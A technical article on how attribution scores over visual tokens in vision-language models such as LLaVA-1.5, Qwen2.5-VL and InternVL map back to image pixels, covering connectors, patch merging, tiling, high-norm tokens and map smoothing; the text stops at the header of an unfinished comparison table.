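# Mapping Visual-Token Attributions Back to Image Pixels in Vision-Language Models

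## How an image becomes visual tokens, and what an attribution over them says

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and produces more text, such as an answer to a question about the image. Most of these models combine two separately trained networks. A vision encoder turns the image into a list of vectors, and a language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A much smaller module, the connector, converts the encoder's vectors into the format in which the language model receives words. The connector's output vectors are the visual tokens.

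An attribution method scores each visual token by how much it mattered to a particular output. Users usually want to know something about the image, such as which part of a scan influenced a diagnosis or whether an answer about a road sign depended on the sign. To find out, they have to map the scores back onto the image. How well this works depends on the connector and on what happens inside the vision encoder before the connector runs.

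### From pixels to visual tokens

The usual vision encoder is a vision transformer, which cuts a fixed-size image into small square patches, often 14 by 14 pixels. A linear layer turns each patch into a vector, and the encoder adds a second vector that marks the patch's position. The resulting vectors pass through a stack of attention layers. Each layer adds to every vector a weighted mixture of the others, with weights computed from the vectors themselves. Many encoders also include a class token, an extra vector that belongs to no patch and summarises the whole image.

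The simplest connector is a one-to-one projection, which transforms each patch vector separately. The first LLaVA model, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), multiplies each patch vector by a single learned matrix. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) replaced that matrix with two layers and a nonlinear function between them, and named the result LLaVA-1.5. Both versions produce one visual token per patch, in the same order. *ReVA* (2026) still uses this design, dropping the class token and passing each of 576 patch vectors through the same kind of two-layer network. The drawback is that a long sequence of visual tokens slows the language model down.

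Patch merging reduces the number of visual tokens by combining each block of neighbouring patches, usually 2 by 2, into one token. InternVL, a family of open models, does this with pixel shuffle, which concatenates the vectors in a block into one longer vector. The merged tokens form a coarser grid.

A resampler has a fixed set of learned vectors, called queries. Each query gathers information from all the patches by cross-attention (attention from one set of vectors to another) and yields one visual token, so the tokens do not keep the patches' grid layout. The best-known resampler, the Q-Former of the BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP models, usually has 32 queries. Idefics2 uses a Perceiver resampler. *Building and better understanding vision-language models* (Laurençon, Marafioti and colleagues, 2024) reports that this resampler can shrink an image to 64 visual tokens, one seventy-seventh of the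 original number, without much loss except on tasks that require reading a lot of text. *Paying More Attention to Image* (Liu, Zheng and Chen, 2024) divides connectors into projectors, which keep one token per patch feature, and resamplers, which output fewer. Patch merging fits neither category well, because it reduces the number of tokens but keeps their spatial order.

Encoders accept only small images, so many models first cut a large image into tiles, then encode each tile separately. They also add a thumbnail of the whole image to give the language model the overall scene. One spot in the image can then contribute to a token from a tile and to another from the thumbnail.

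### Scores over visual tokens

A token attribution assigns each visual token a number for one chosen output, such as the language model's score for "Yes" as the next word. Attention-based attribution uses a text token's attention weights on the visual tokens, from one layer or averaged over several. Gradient-based attribution measures how fast the output changes as a token's vector changes. Token ablation replaces a token with an uninformative vector and measures how much the output changes. The logit lens, a less common source, converts a visual token's internal state into scores over the vocabulary and uses the score of the chosen word. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) starts from these scores.

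Scores from different attribution methods do not share a scale or even a sign. Attention weights are never negative. Integrated gradients, the most common gradient method, adds up gradients along a path from a blank baseline input to the real one, and its scores can be negative. The scores of all tokens, text included, sum to the difference between the model's output on the real input and its output on the baseline, a useful property called completeness. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) applies the method to a vision-language model with a black image as the visual baseline, then takes absolute values, so the results no longer show whether a token supported the answer or counted against it.

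Attention scores have problems of their own, which even a perfect placement on the image would not fix. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Cropping*, observe that some visual tokens receive heavy attention whatever the question is. To correct for this, they run the model with and without the question, subtract one attention map from the other, and keep only the positive part. They also found that the most informative layer changes with the task. On questions about whether an object is present, the effect of the question on visual attention peaked in the middle layers, while on questions that need reasoning it was broader and generally higher in later layers. Two analysts who pick different layers can therefore draw different maps for the same answer. Chen, Tan and Shen (2026), in *Listening makes Vision Clear for VLMs*, show an attention map for the "neck" of a duck that highlights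 the wing.

### The easy case: LLaVA-1.5

LLaVA-1.5 cuts a 336 by 336 pixel input into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which makes a 24 by 24 grid of 576 patches. The connector projects each patch to one visual token, and the 576 tokens arrive in raster order, left to right along each row, starting from the top.

The original LLaVA-1.5 code pads a photograph 1000 pixels wide and 600 high to a square, adding 200 rows of uniform filler above and 200 below, and then shrinks the 1000 by 1000 result to 336 by 336. Each patch in the 24 by 24 grid therefore covers about 41.7 pixels of the padded square in each direction. Counting from 0, token 300 lies in row 12 and column 12 of the grid, because 300 = 12 × 24 + 12. It covers pixels 500 to 542 of the padded square both horizontally and vertically. After subtracting the 200 rows of filler above the photograph, its position in the photograph is 500 to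 542 horizontally and 300 to 342 vertically.

Filler takes up 40% of the padded square. Rows 0 to 3 and rows 20 to 23 of the token grid are entirely filler, which accounts for 192 of the 576 tokens, and rows 4 and 19 are four-fifths filler. Scores on those 192 tokens don't correspond to any part of the photograph. Cropping the heat map to the photograph's outline discards these scores, so anyone who does this should first check how much of the total attribution they make up.

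Software can also get the padding setting wrong. Hugging Face's *LLaVa* page, which documents a widely used version of the model, tells users to turn padding on to match the original code's outputs. The user enhaoz reported in *image processing is different from the github version* that the ported model seemed to crop images to a square instead, and *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) also describes LLaVA's processing as a crop. A centre crop of the same photograph keeps only columns 200 to 800. Each patch then covers 25 by 25 pixels, token 300 covers columns 500 to 525 and rows 300 to 325, and token 0, which covered only filler under padding, covers part of the top edge. A map drawn with the wrong convention will still look plausible, even though it is stretched or squeezed by a factor of 1.67 about the centre.

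Analysts commonly reshape the 576 scores into a 24 by 24 table and enlarge it to the size of the image. Chen and colleagues use bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring values, while *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) uses nearest-neighbour interpolation, which leaves visible squares. The choice affects how precise a map appears. If token 300 has a score of 1 and every other token 0, the nearest-neighbour map shows one square 42 pixels wide, and the bilinear map shows a smooth bump 83 pixels wide, about twice the width of the patch. Neither map contains any detail finer than a patch, though the bilinear one appears to.

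Mapping token attributions back to image pixels relies on two assumptions. The first is that the visual tokens form a single grid in raster order. Zhu and colleagues assert a "strict spatial isomorphism" between the token sequence and the image, while Chen and colleagues state the correspondence as an assumption. It holds by construction in LLaVA-1.5. Tiling complicates it because the language model then receives more than one grid, and it fails with a resampler because the order of the queries doesn't correspond to positions in the image. The second assumption is that each token still represents its own patch. No connector can guarantee this, because the encoder has already mixed information between patches by the time the connector receives them.

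### The token-to-patch matrix

One piece of notation covers the easy case and the harder ones. Write the token attributions as a row of numbers *a*, with one entry for each visual token. Let *M* be the token-to-patch matrix, a table with one row for each visual token and one column for each patch, in which the entry in row *i* and column *j* gives patch *j*'s share in token *i*. The patch-level map *p* is the product of the two:

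$$p = aM, \qquad p_j = \sum_i a_i M_{ij}.$$

The rule divides each token's score among the patches in proportion to their shares, then adds up what each patch receives. If every row of *M* sums to 1, the map has the same total as the token scores. A map made this way is called a composed map.

For LLaVA-1.5, *M* is the 576 × 576 identity matrix. Multiplying by it changes nothing, so analysts of such models can skip the step without noticing. Under patch merging, *M* has fewer rows than columns, and each row is nonzero only for the patches of one block. Under a resampler, each query can draw on every patch, so *M* is dense and every entry may be above zero.

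Suppose a resampler produces two tokens, each drawing on the same four patches. The first token takes shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 from the patches, and the second takes 0.25 from each. If the attribution gives the first token 0.2 and the second 0.8, the composed map is 0.34, 0.22, 0.22 and 0.22. The second token has four times the attribution, but it raises every patch equally, so the map's peak comes from the less important token. A composed map from a resampler can therefore show a clear hot spot that reflects only a small part of what drove the answer.

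The entries of *M* can come from the vision encoder instead of the connector. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* computes its image maps as this kind of weighted sum and takes each visual token's spatial map from the encoder's attention weights. A composed map therefore depends on a chosen account of how patches contribute to tokens, and is only as good as that account.

### Where a token's information came from, and whether it records the place

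The matrix *M* records which patches a visual token drew its information from, but not whether the token encodes where those patches were. A token might take all its information from a top-left patch showing a red ball, yet encode only the ball and its colour. Its row in *M* would be correct, but no one could recover the ball's position from the token. Another token might encode the ball's position accurately even though it collected information from fifty scattered patches.

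To learn where a token's information came from, researchers trace weights through the network or change parts of the image and observe how the token changes. To learn whether a token encodes position, they train a probe, a small model trained to predict the position from the token's vector. A heat map relies only on where the information came from. A claim that the language model can distinguish left from right in the picture depends more on whether the tokens encode position, although the model in LLaVA-1.5 can also get position from the token order, because token 300 occupies the same place in the sequence for every image.

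### Mixing inside the vision encoder

Even for LLaVA-1.5, the identity matrix describes only the connector. Neo and colleagues point out that attention in an image encoder is bidirectional, so every patch can draw on every other. LLaVA takes its features from the encoder's second-to-last layer by default, and by then the vector at position 300 depends on all 576 patches. Each layer adds to a vector instead of replacing it, so much of a patch's own content tends to stay at its position, though the architecture doesn't guarantee this.

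The clearest departures are a small number of patch tokens with very large norms (a token's norm is the length of its vector). Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found them in several encoders and studied them in DINOv2, which learns from images without labels. About 2% of the tokens had norms roughly ten times those of the rest, mostly in uniform background, on patches that closely resembled their neighbours. Linear probes recovered the position of 41.7% of ordinary tokens but only 22.8% of high-norm ones, and reconstructed the patch's pixels less well from the high-norm tokens. But a classifier given one token per image identified aircraft models with 79.1% accuracy from a high-norm token and 17.1% from an ordinary one. On the more general ImageNet dataset, the gap was much smaller, at 69.0% against 65.8%. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the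 network reuses the tokens of redundant patches to store information about the whole image. When they trained encoders with a few extra tokens that belong to no patch, called registers, the high norms disappeared from the patch tokens.

Neo and colleagues have since used "register tokens" to mean the patch tokens themselves when they have unusually large norms and seem to hold information about the whole image. They found about three per image in LLaVA-1.5, counting tokens whose norms were more than two standard deviations from the mean.

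The evidence that high-norm tokens summarize the image is mixed. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests on more encoders and confirmed the main results for the largest DINOv2 model. In OpenCLIP-B, which belongs to the same family of encoders as LLaVA's, high-norm tokens again classified images better than ordinary ones (69.5% against 59.2%) and reconstructed pixels worse. The probe predicted the exact position of 8.2% of high-norm tokens and 6.8% of ordinary ones, but its average error was larger for high-norm tokens. They also found tokens that draw very high attention without having a high norm, so a filter based on norms will not catch every misleading spot in an attention map. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026), a study of encoders that learn without labels, associates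 high-norm tokens more with structure and texture than with high-level concepts, which fits poorly with the idea that they summarize the image.

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the high norms to a few neurons. By editing those neurons' activations, they could move the high-norm tokens to any patch, or into one added token outside the image. They also showed that a token given a high norm no longer usefully represents its own patch. CLIP, the encoder behind LLaVA, can misclassify an object when someone writes a misleading word on it, and such attacks succeeded 50.5% of the time in their test. Moving the high norms onto the written word cut the rate to 7.5%, about the same as painting over the word (7.6%).

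The high-norm tokens also affect attention in the language model. In LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, a relative of LLaVA-1.5, Jiang and colleagues found that these tokens appear as bright spots in the attention from the answer to the visual tokens. The added token removed those spots and left the average score over eight benchmarks unchanged at 46.2. Their only evidence that the maps became more informative is a set of example images. In one example, where the question is about the man closest to the camera, the cleaned map showed the model attending to the wrong place.

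## Pooling and patch merging

LLaVA-1.5's connector preserves the patch grid, so the only uncertainty about a token's location comes from mixing inside the encoder. Pooling and patch merging also shrink the grid by combining blocks of patches. The architecture fixes these blocks in advance, so the block size and grid width are enough to work out which pixels a token covers. But the architecture determines how much each patch in the block contributed only in the simplest case.

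### From token number to pixels

Let *s* be the side of a patch in pixels, *r* the number of patches along each side of a block, and *w* the number of tokens in one row of the merged grid. Counting from 0, token *k* lies in row *R* and column *C*, where

$$R = \lfloor k/w \rfloor, \qquad C = k \bmod w,$$

and it covers this square of the encoder's input:

$$rsC \le x < rs(C+1), \qquad rsR \le y < rs(R+1).$$

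The same formula applies to average pooling, pixel shuffle and learned mergers, which differ only in how they combine the vectors inside a block. Setting *r* to 1 gives the formula for LLaVA-1.5.

The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes patches 14 pixels wide and a connector that groups adjacent patches in fours. *Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports 576 patches entering this connector and 144 tokens leaving it. For a square input, that is a 24 by 24 grid of patches and a 12 by 12 grid of tokens, each covering 28 by 28 pixels. Counting from zero, token 100 is in row 8 and column 4, so it covers pixels 112 to 140 horizontally and 224 to 252 vertically. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) describes how InternVL3.5 takes a 448 by 448 input and reduces a 32 by 32 grid to 16 by 16. Its tokens also cover 28 by 28 pixels,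 but token 100 is in row 6, so it covers pixels 168 to 196 vertically.

The token count alone doesn't give the width of the grid. Qwen models roughly preserve the image's aspect ratio, so 144 tokens could form a grid of 12 by 12 or 9 by 16, and a map drawn with the wrong width puts scores in the wrong places. The block size can vary too. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) reports that the standard InternVL3.5 models always turn 1,024 patch vectors into 256 tokens, while the Flash variants set the compression rate separately for each image. For those variants, an analyst has to record *r* along with the scores.

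### What each connector does inside a block

Average pooling replaces the vectors in a block with their mean:

$$t_k = \frac{1}{r^2} \sum_{j \in B(k)} v_j,$$

where *B(k)* is the set of patches in block *k* and *v* stands for a patch vector. Each row of the token-to-patch matrix then holds the value 1/*r*² for the patches in its block and 0 elsewhere. Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, pools a 64 by 64 grid down to 16 by 16, according to Gu, Sie and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, so each patch has a share of one sixteenth. The DeCo connector, an alternative to resamplers, also pools. LLaVA-OneVision shrinks its grid by bilinear interpolation instead, as *PACT* (2025) notes. The weights are then unequal, but they depend only on the geometry of the two grids, so an analyst can still compute the matrix exactly.

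Pixel shuffle only concatenates the vectors in a block, without averaging them:

$$z_k = [\,v_1;\; v_2;\; \dots;\; v_{r^2}\,].$$

Pixel unshuffle makes the grid *r* times smaller in each direction and each vector *z* *r*² times as long as a patch vector, according to *A Survey of Token Compression for Efficient Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025). The survey uses this name because "pixel shuffle" originally meant the reverse step in image processing, but model descriptions use both names. At this point the *r*² patches are still in separate parts of the long vector, and no information is lost.

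The mixing comes in the next step, a small network that maps the long vector to the length the language model expects. Qwen2.5-VL's learned merger does the same thing in one module, concatenating four vectors and passing them through two layers. For a 2 by 2 block, both designs compute something close to

$$t_k = W_2\,\phi(A_1 v_1 + A_2 v_2 + A_3 v_3 + A_4 v_4 + b_1) + b_2,$$

where the *A* and *W* matrices and the *b* vectors are learned and φ is a nonlinear function. Each position in the block has its own matrix. Pooling followed by a projection is the special case in which all four matrices are equal, and nothing in training forces them to be. The figures in *Lost in Embeddings* also show that the merger compresses: four vectors of 1,280 numbers go in, 5,120 in all, and one vector of 3,584 comes out. How well a trained network can rebuild the four originals from the result is a question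 for reconstruction experiments.

### Splitting a token's score among its patches

Most maps of merged tokens colour the whole 28-pixel square with the token's score, which amounts to splitting the score equally among its four patches. This split matches the connector's weights under average pooling, but it is only a convention when the merger is learned.

To replace the convention with a measurement, an analyst can take gradients one step earlier, at the patch vectors that enter the merger. Let *y* be the output under study, such as the score of the word "Yes". The contribution of patch *j* is

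$$c_j = v_j \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial v_j} = v_j \cdot \left(\frac{\partial t_k}{\partial v_j}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial y}{\partial t_k}.$$

The last factor is the gradient that token-level methods already compute, and it is the same for all four patches. The middle factor, which can differ between patches, describes how the merger's output changes with patch *j*.

Suppose each patch vector is a single number, the four values are 2, 1, 1 and 4, and the output rises by 1 when the merged token rises by 1. A merger with weights 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 produces a token of 1.7, to which the patches contribute 1.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. An even split would give each patch 0.425, including the fourth, which had no effect. Average pooling of the same values produces a token of 2, with contributions of 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 1, so contributions can differ even when the weights are equal. A patch token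 with an unusually large norm can dominate its block's average, which matters because such tokens often represent their own patch poorly.

With average pooling, the four patches' contributions sum exactly to the pooled vector's gradient-times-input score. With a learned merger they generally don't, because the merger has a nonlinear function and constant terms. Integrated gradients, computed from a baseline to the actual patch vectors, restores completeness over the whole input. But the scores of the four patches in a block may still not sum to the score the same method gives their merged token, because a straight path between patch vectors becomes curved after the merger.

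These vectors may also be out of raster order when extracted, because some implementations store the four patches of each block one after another so that the merger can concatenate them easily. Reshaping such a list directly into a grid puts some patches in the wrong positions.

### The resolution floor

A word 10 pixels wide and 10 pixels high covers 100 of the 784 pixels in a 28-by-28-pixel token. The token has one score, so no processing of that score can separate the word from the other 684 pixels. Gradients at the patch vectors narrow the region to 14 by 14 pixels, but the word still fills only about half of it. The word may also cross a token boundary. If it can start at any pixel, it lies entirely inside one token in 46% of positions, and two or four tokens share it in the rest.

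This limits the map, but the model may still recognize the word from what the token encodes. An accurate answer about small text therefore doesn't show that the heat map resolves that text.

The resolution floor applies to the resized image, so it can be much coarser in the original. In *Understanding How MLLMs Describe Artworks Using Token Activation Maps*, Fanelli, Cetinic and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen2-VL on paintings with at most 1,280 visual tokens per image, each covering 28 by 28 pixels, for a total of about one million pixels. Under that limit, a 4000 by 3000 photograph would have to shrink by a factor of almost 3.5 in each direction, and each token would cover about 97 by 97 pixels of the original.

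Merging larger blocks makes token attributions coarser still. A 512 by 512 image in 16-pixel patches gives 1,024 patches, and merging them 4 by 4 would leave 64 tokens, each covering 64 by 64 pixels. *SmolVLM* (2025) reports that higher merging ratios hurt tasks that need precise localization, such as reading text, although small models benefit from stronger compression overall.

### Projecting a mask onto the token grid

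Many experiments map in the opposite direction, from an object's outline or another model's saliency map to visual tokens. The choice of tokens depends on the overlap rule.

A square object 60 pixels wide, with its top-left corner at pixel 20 in both directions, overlaps 9 tokens on a grid of 28-pixel tokens. A rule that selects every overlapping token therefore gives the object 9 tokens. If the object must fill more than half of a token, it gets 4, and if it must fill the whole token, it gets 1. The 9 overlapping tokens cover 7,056 pixels, and the object fills 51% of that area. On an unmerged 14-pixel grid, the object overlaps 25 tokens and fills 73% of their area. Selecting every overlapping token never misses part of the object, but it includes more background after merging.

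Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, use the single-pixel rule and then shrink or widen the selection by one or two tokens. In LLaVA-1.5, the objects in their dataset take up 8% of the tokens on average. Shrinking the selection by one token cuts this to 3%, and widening it by one raises it to 14%. In InternVL3.5's view of the whole image, the shares are 13%, 4% and 23%. Part of the difference comes from InternVL's coarser grid, and part may come from LLaVA's padding, which makes every object a smaller fraction of the input. Widening by one token also covers more distance in InternVL, where a token spans a sixteenth of the image's width, compared with a twenty-fourth in LLaVA.

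The choice of overlap rule can greatly change the results. The 7B version of LLaVA-1.5 located 35.3% of objects correctly. This fell to 31.7% when Schaumlöffel and colleagues blanked the shrunken selection of tokens, and to 5.9% when they blanked the full selection. A researcher who used a stricter overlap rule could therefore conclude from the same model that an object's own tokens hardly matter.

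Saliency maps add a further step, because each patch has a graded score. *SAGE* (Song and Yoo, 2026) computes a relevance score for each patch with a separate vision encoder, resizes the scores to the token grid by nearest-neighbour interpolation, and keeps the highest-scoring tokens. When the grid shrinks by half in each direction, this interpolation uses only one of the four patches in each block. If the scores in a block are 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the token gets 0.9 or 0.1 depending on which patch the software uses, whereas averaging would give 0.3. The paper's appendix instead describes applying the cut-off to patches before aligning them with the token grid, which can select different tokens. *SAGE* then raises the attention scores of selected tokens by 5 and lowers the rest by 2, so missing the cut-off reduces a token's attention relative to a selected one by a factor of about 1,100.

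### Smoothing and upsampling: Token Activation Map

A 16 by 16 map stretched over a 448 by 448 image has 256 independent values for 200,704 pixels. Interpolation hides this coarseness, and smoothing hides it further. *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method whose results show how much smoothing can improve a map's appearance and measured accuracy.

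The method draws one map for each word the model generates. It multiplies the language model's last-layer vector at each visual token by the output weights for the generated word and keeps the positive values. This is close to a logit lens applied at the last layer. Earlier words can leave traces in the map. In one example, the map for "fork" highlighted the plate because the model had already written "plate". To remove these traces, the method averages the maps of all earlier tokens, weighted by how strongly each relates to the current word, scales the average to fit the current map by least squares, and subtracts it.

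The last step is a filter. For each position, it sorts the nine values in a 3 by 3 window and takes a weighted average that favours the middle-ranked values. On a grid of 28-pixel tokens, the window spans 84 pixels. If one token scores 1 and its eight neighbours score 0, the filter's formula (with weights scaled to sum to 1) gives about 0.06 at every position whose window contains that token. The filter suppresses isolated peaks as if they were noise, so it would also suppress the peak from a small word that fills only one token.

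Li and colleagues tested the method on captions of everyday photographs from the COCO dataset, using Qwen2-VL-2B. For object words, they mainly measured the area where the thresholded map overlaps a human-drawn outline of the object, divided by the area the two cover together.

| Version of the map | Overlap with objects (%) | Combined score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unprocessed | 21.23 | 30.14 |
| Subtraction only | 22.41 | 33.84 |
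| Filter only | 24.82 | 31.57 |
| Subtraction and ordinary Gaussian blur | 26.56 | 38.16 |
| Subtraction and the new filter | 27.37 | 39.10 |

The combined score is also higher when maps stay dark for words such as "the", and most of the subtraction's benefit is in this part of the score. The overlap with objects improves mainly through smoothing, and an ordinary blur achieves most of that gain. Objects are compact regions, so a smoothed map tends to match their outlines better even if it is no closer to what the model used. On GranDf, a second dataset, the overlap rose only from 17.85% to 18.65%.

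Li and colleagues acknowledge that these scores measure plausibility, meaning agreement with what a person would mark, and not faithfulness to the model's computation. They argue that the usual faithfulness test doesn't suit models that generate text, because hiding part of the image changes the words that follow. Schaumlöffel and colleagues avoid this problem in one of their experiments by holding the answer fixed and measuring the probability the model assigns to it. Li and colleagues' other objection concerns compute, since such tests need many runs of the model. In a placebo check, they replaced a word's map with that of a random earlier word, and the overlap fell to 6.2%. This is good evidence that the maps are specific to their words, as faithful maps would also have to be.

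Fanelli and colleagues applied the method to 12,878 phrases from descriptions of paintings and measured how spread out each map was. Their measure, normalized entropy, is 1 for an even map and 0 for a map with all its weight on one token. Phrases for concrete objects averaged 0.953, and phrases for moods averaged 0.968. On a grid of 1,280 tokens, a map spread evenly over about 71% of the image would also score 0.953. For concrete objects, the top tenth of the tokens held 30% of the weight, so the maps do have peaks, but a colour scale stretched from the lowest to the highest value makes them look far more concentrated than they are. Fanelli and colleagues averaged the maps of all the tokens in a phrase, which spreads the weight further, but the ordering of phrase types was the same at every phrase length.

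### Tokens that the model drops or merges by content

Pooling and pixel shuffle work the same way on every image, while other schemes use the content to decide which tokens to remove or combine. FastV ranks visual tokens by the attention they receive and drops the lowest, while Token Merging (ToMe) combines token vectors. PACT prunes tokens and clusters the rest, on the grounds that merging neighbours does not remove irrelevant tokens.

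After tokens are dropped or merged, attributions can be mapped back to the image only if the software records where each remaining token came from. With dropping, each remaining token keeps its original row in the token-to-patch matrix, and the columns for the dropped patches contain only zeros. With merging, the row for a token that averages five others has 1/5 in each of five columns, and the corresponding patches may be scattered across the image. Without the record, the error can go unnoticed. For example, dropping three quarters of 256 tokens leaves 64, which can be reshaped into an 8 by 8 grid, but positions in the resulting heat map don't correspond to positions in the image.

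The record is necessary, but it doesn't show where the information came from. In the scheme of Gu and colleagues, a learned gate deletes visual tokens after the first five layers of the language model or, in another version, of a text-and-image encoder. The remaining tokens keep their original position numbers, but by then they have absorbed information from the deleted tokens through attention. With 80% of the visual tokens deleted, the models kept 90 to 96% of their original performance on questions about charts and text in photographs. This may be partly because of the absorbed information and partly because such questions depend on a small area of the image.

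An attribution's coverage therefore depends on where in the model the analyst computes it. All 256 tokens are present at the input, so gradients taken there include the effect of any information that deleted tokens passed on in the first five layers. These gradients miss a token's influence on which other tokens the gate deleted, because a hard cut-off has no useful gradient. Attention maps from later layers cover only the surviving tokens. In the Gemma 3 version, image tokens can't attend to a question that comes after the image, so the same tokens survive whatever the user asks. A dark area in such a map may mean only that the gate removed those tokens before the question had any effect.

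### Extra features at the same position

Qwen3-VL uses a 2 by 2 merger but also sends image features into the language model at several depths, a design called DeepStack. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes separate mergers that take features from several layers of the vision encoder. Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, call the ordinary visual tokens the main entry and the added features the later entries. In Qwen3-VL, there are three later entries, which the model adds to the outputs of the first three layers:

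$$h^{(\ell)}_k = f_\ell\big(h^{(\ell-1)}\big)_k + u^{(\ell)}_k, \qquad \ell = 1, 2, 3.$$

Here *h* is the internal state at token *k*, *f* is the layer's usual computation, and *u* is the later entry. All four entries share one grid, so the pixel formula applies to each, and their attributions can be added token by token.

Attribution at the input embedding covers only the main entry point for image features. Integrated gradients computed there sum to the effect of blanking that entry while the later entries still carry the real image. This effect can be smaller or larger than the effect of blanking the image at every entry. Token ablation at the input has the same gap, because the blanked token receives real features again one layer later.

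Du and colleagues recoloured one object in a photograph and gave the edited version to either the main entry (the input embedding) or the later entries. In the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL, editing the main entry changed 65 to 74% of answers about the object's colour, while editing the later entries changed none. For colour questions on clear photographs, the input embedding of these models therefore captures nearly everything that decides the answer. In the original DeepStack model, by contrast, 63% of answers followed the later entries and 5% followed the main one. Its later entries also sample the image twice as densely in each direction, so they need a separate token-to-patch matrix.

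Qwen3-VL relied less on the main entry when that entry was degraded. In a stripe-orientation test, conflicting later features changed 20% of the 32B model's answers when the main entry was clean and 81% when it was mildly blurred. Blanking a token at the input does more damage than a mild blur, so ablating only at the input may underestimate how much the model relied on that part of the image.

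## Image tiles and thumbnails

When a vision-language model cuts an image into tiles, its language model receives a grid of visual tokens from each tile, usually along with a coarser grid from a thumbnail of the whole image. To draw token scores on the image, an analyst has to know the order of the grids and decide how to handle tokens that cover the same spot.

### How a model cuts up an image

OpenGVLab's model page *InternVL3_5-8B* includes the preprocessing code for InternVL-3.5. The code lists every grid of up to 12 tiles, such as 3 columns by 2 rows, and picks the one whose ratio of columns to rows is closest to the image's ratio of width to height. It then resizes the image to fill that grid at 448 by 448 pixels per tile and crops the tiles row by row from the top left. If there is more than one tile, it also resizes the whole image to 448 by 448 pixels and adds this thumbnail after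 the last tile.

The vision encoder processes each tile and the thumbnail separately. Pixel shuffle then reduces each one's output to 256 tokens, and the model joins all the tokens into one sequence. InternVL's code and documentation often use "patch" to mean a tile, so a variable that counts patches may be counting 448-pixel squares.

The resizing distorts the image unless a grid has the same aspect ratio. *Expanding Performance Boundaries of Open-Source Multimodal Models* (2024) describes the same procedure for InternVL 2.5 and explains that it matches the ratios to keep distortion low. A 1920 by 1080 video frame has a ratio of 1.78, which no grid of 12 or fewer tiles matches. The closest ratio is 2, so the frame is resized to 1792 by 896 pixels in a 4 by 2 grid, and each tile token covers about 30 by 34 pixels of the original.

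An image's shape affects the number of tiles more than its size does. A 640 by 480 photograph matches a 4 by 3 grid exactly, so the code enlarges it 2.8 times in each direction and cuts it into 12 tiles. Size matters when several grids fit equally well, as with a square image. The code then moves to a larger grid only if the image has more than half as many pixels as that grid holds. A 600 by 600 image gets one tile, an 896 by 896 image gets four, and a 1000 by 1000 image gets nine. For the 896-pixel image, *VTCBench* (2025) also counts four tiles and a thumbnail, or 1,280 tokens. In the tests of *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, the number of tiles stayed the same across input sizes for most questions.

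After the enlargement, each tile token covers only 10 by 10 pixels of the 640 by 480 photograph. Enlarging the photograph adds no detail, but the finer grid may still help the model. In *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) collected questions that a model answered wrongly from the whole image but correctly once it also received a high-resolution crop. For InternVL3, they enlarged the cropped region using only the pixels the model had already received. This fixed 74% of the failures on two benchmarks, compared with 2% when they enlarged a random region of the same size.

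The maximum number of tiles is a setting that varies between studies. Schaumlöffel and colleagues allowed six tiles, *Not All Error Yields to Scale* allowed 12, and *R3Sieve* (2026) allowed 36, which can give 9,472 tokens for one image. According to *How Far Are We to GPT-4V?* (2024), InternVL 1.5 was trained with up to 12 tiles and could handle up to 40 in testing. With a maximum of 12, the code cuts a 3000 by 2000 photograph into 6 tiles, and each tile token covers about 63 by 63 original pixels. With a maximum of 36, it cuts the photograph into 24 tiles, and each token covers about 31 by 31 pixels. Analysts need to save the grid along with the scores, because six tiles could form a grid of 3 by 2, 2 by 3, 6 by 1 or 1 by 6.

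Encoding the tiles separately also means that, inside the vision encoder, a tile token can draw only on the pixels of its own tile, apart from a slight blur across the edges from resizing. A high-norm token may therefore hold information about its whole tile, but not about the whole image. Thumbnail tokens can draw on the whole image.

### One photograph in four models

LLaVA-NeXT, the 2024 successor to LLaVA-1.5, chooses a canvas from a short list of sizes built from 336-pixel tiles, fits the image to it without changing the image's proportions, and pads the leftover space. For a photograph 1500 pixels wide and 1000 high, it picks a 672 by 672 canvas with 2 by 2 tiles. The photograph fills 672 by 448 pixels of the canvas, with 112 rows of padding above it and 112 below.

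The encoder turns each tile into a 24 by 24 grid of tokens. LLaVA-NeXT joins the four grids into one 48 by 48 grid and removes the top eight and bottom eight rows, which contain only filler. It then ends each remaining row with a newline token, a learned vector that is the same for every row and image. The thumbnail, a squashed 336 by 336 copy of the whole photograph, supplies 576 more tokens, which come first in the sequence.

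The filler still influences the remaining tokens after the filler tokens are removed, because the encoder has already mixed the filler with the photograph inside each tile. Removal also works on whole rows, so a few rows that are partly filler can remain at other image sizes.

Some newer models don't need tiles. *ERASE* (2026) describes tiling as a response to encoders with a fixed input size and contrasts it with Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, whose encoders accept configurable resolutions. These models resize the image so that each side is a whole number of tokens, then produce a single grid. Each token covers 28 by 28 input pixels in Qwen2.5-VL and, according to Ge and colleagues, 32 by 32 in Qwen3-VL. The table shows what each model does with the 1500 by 1000 photograph.

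| Model | Views | Tokens | Order | Original pixels per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
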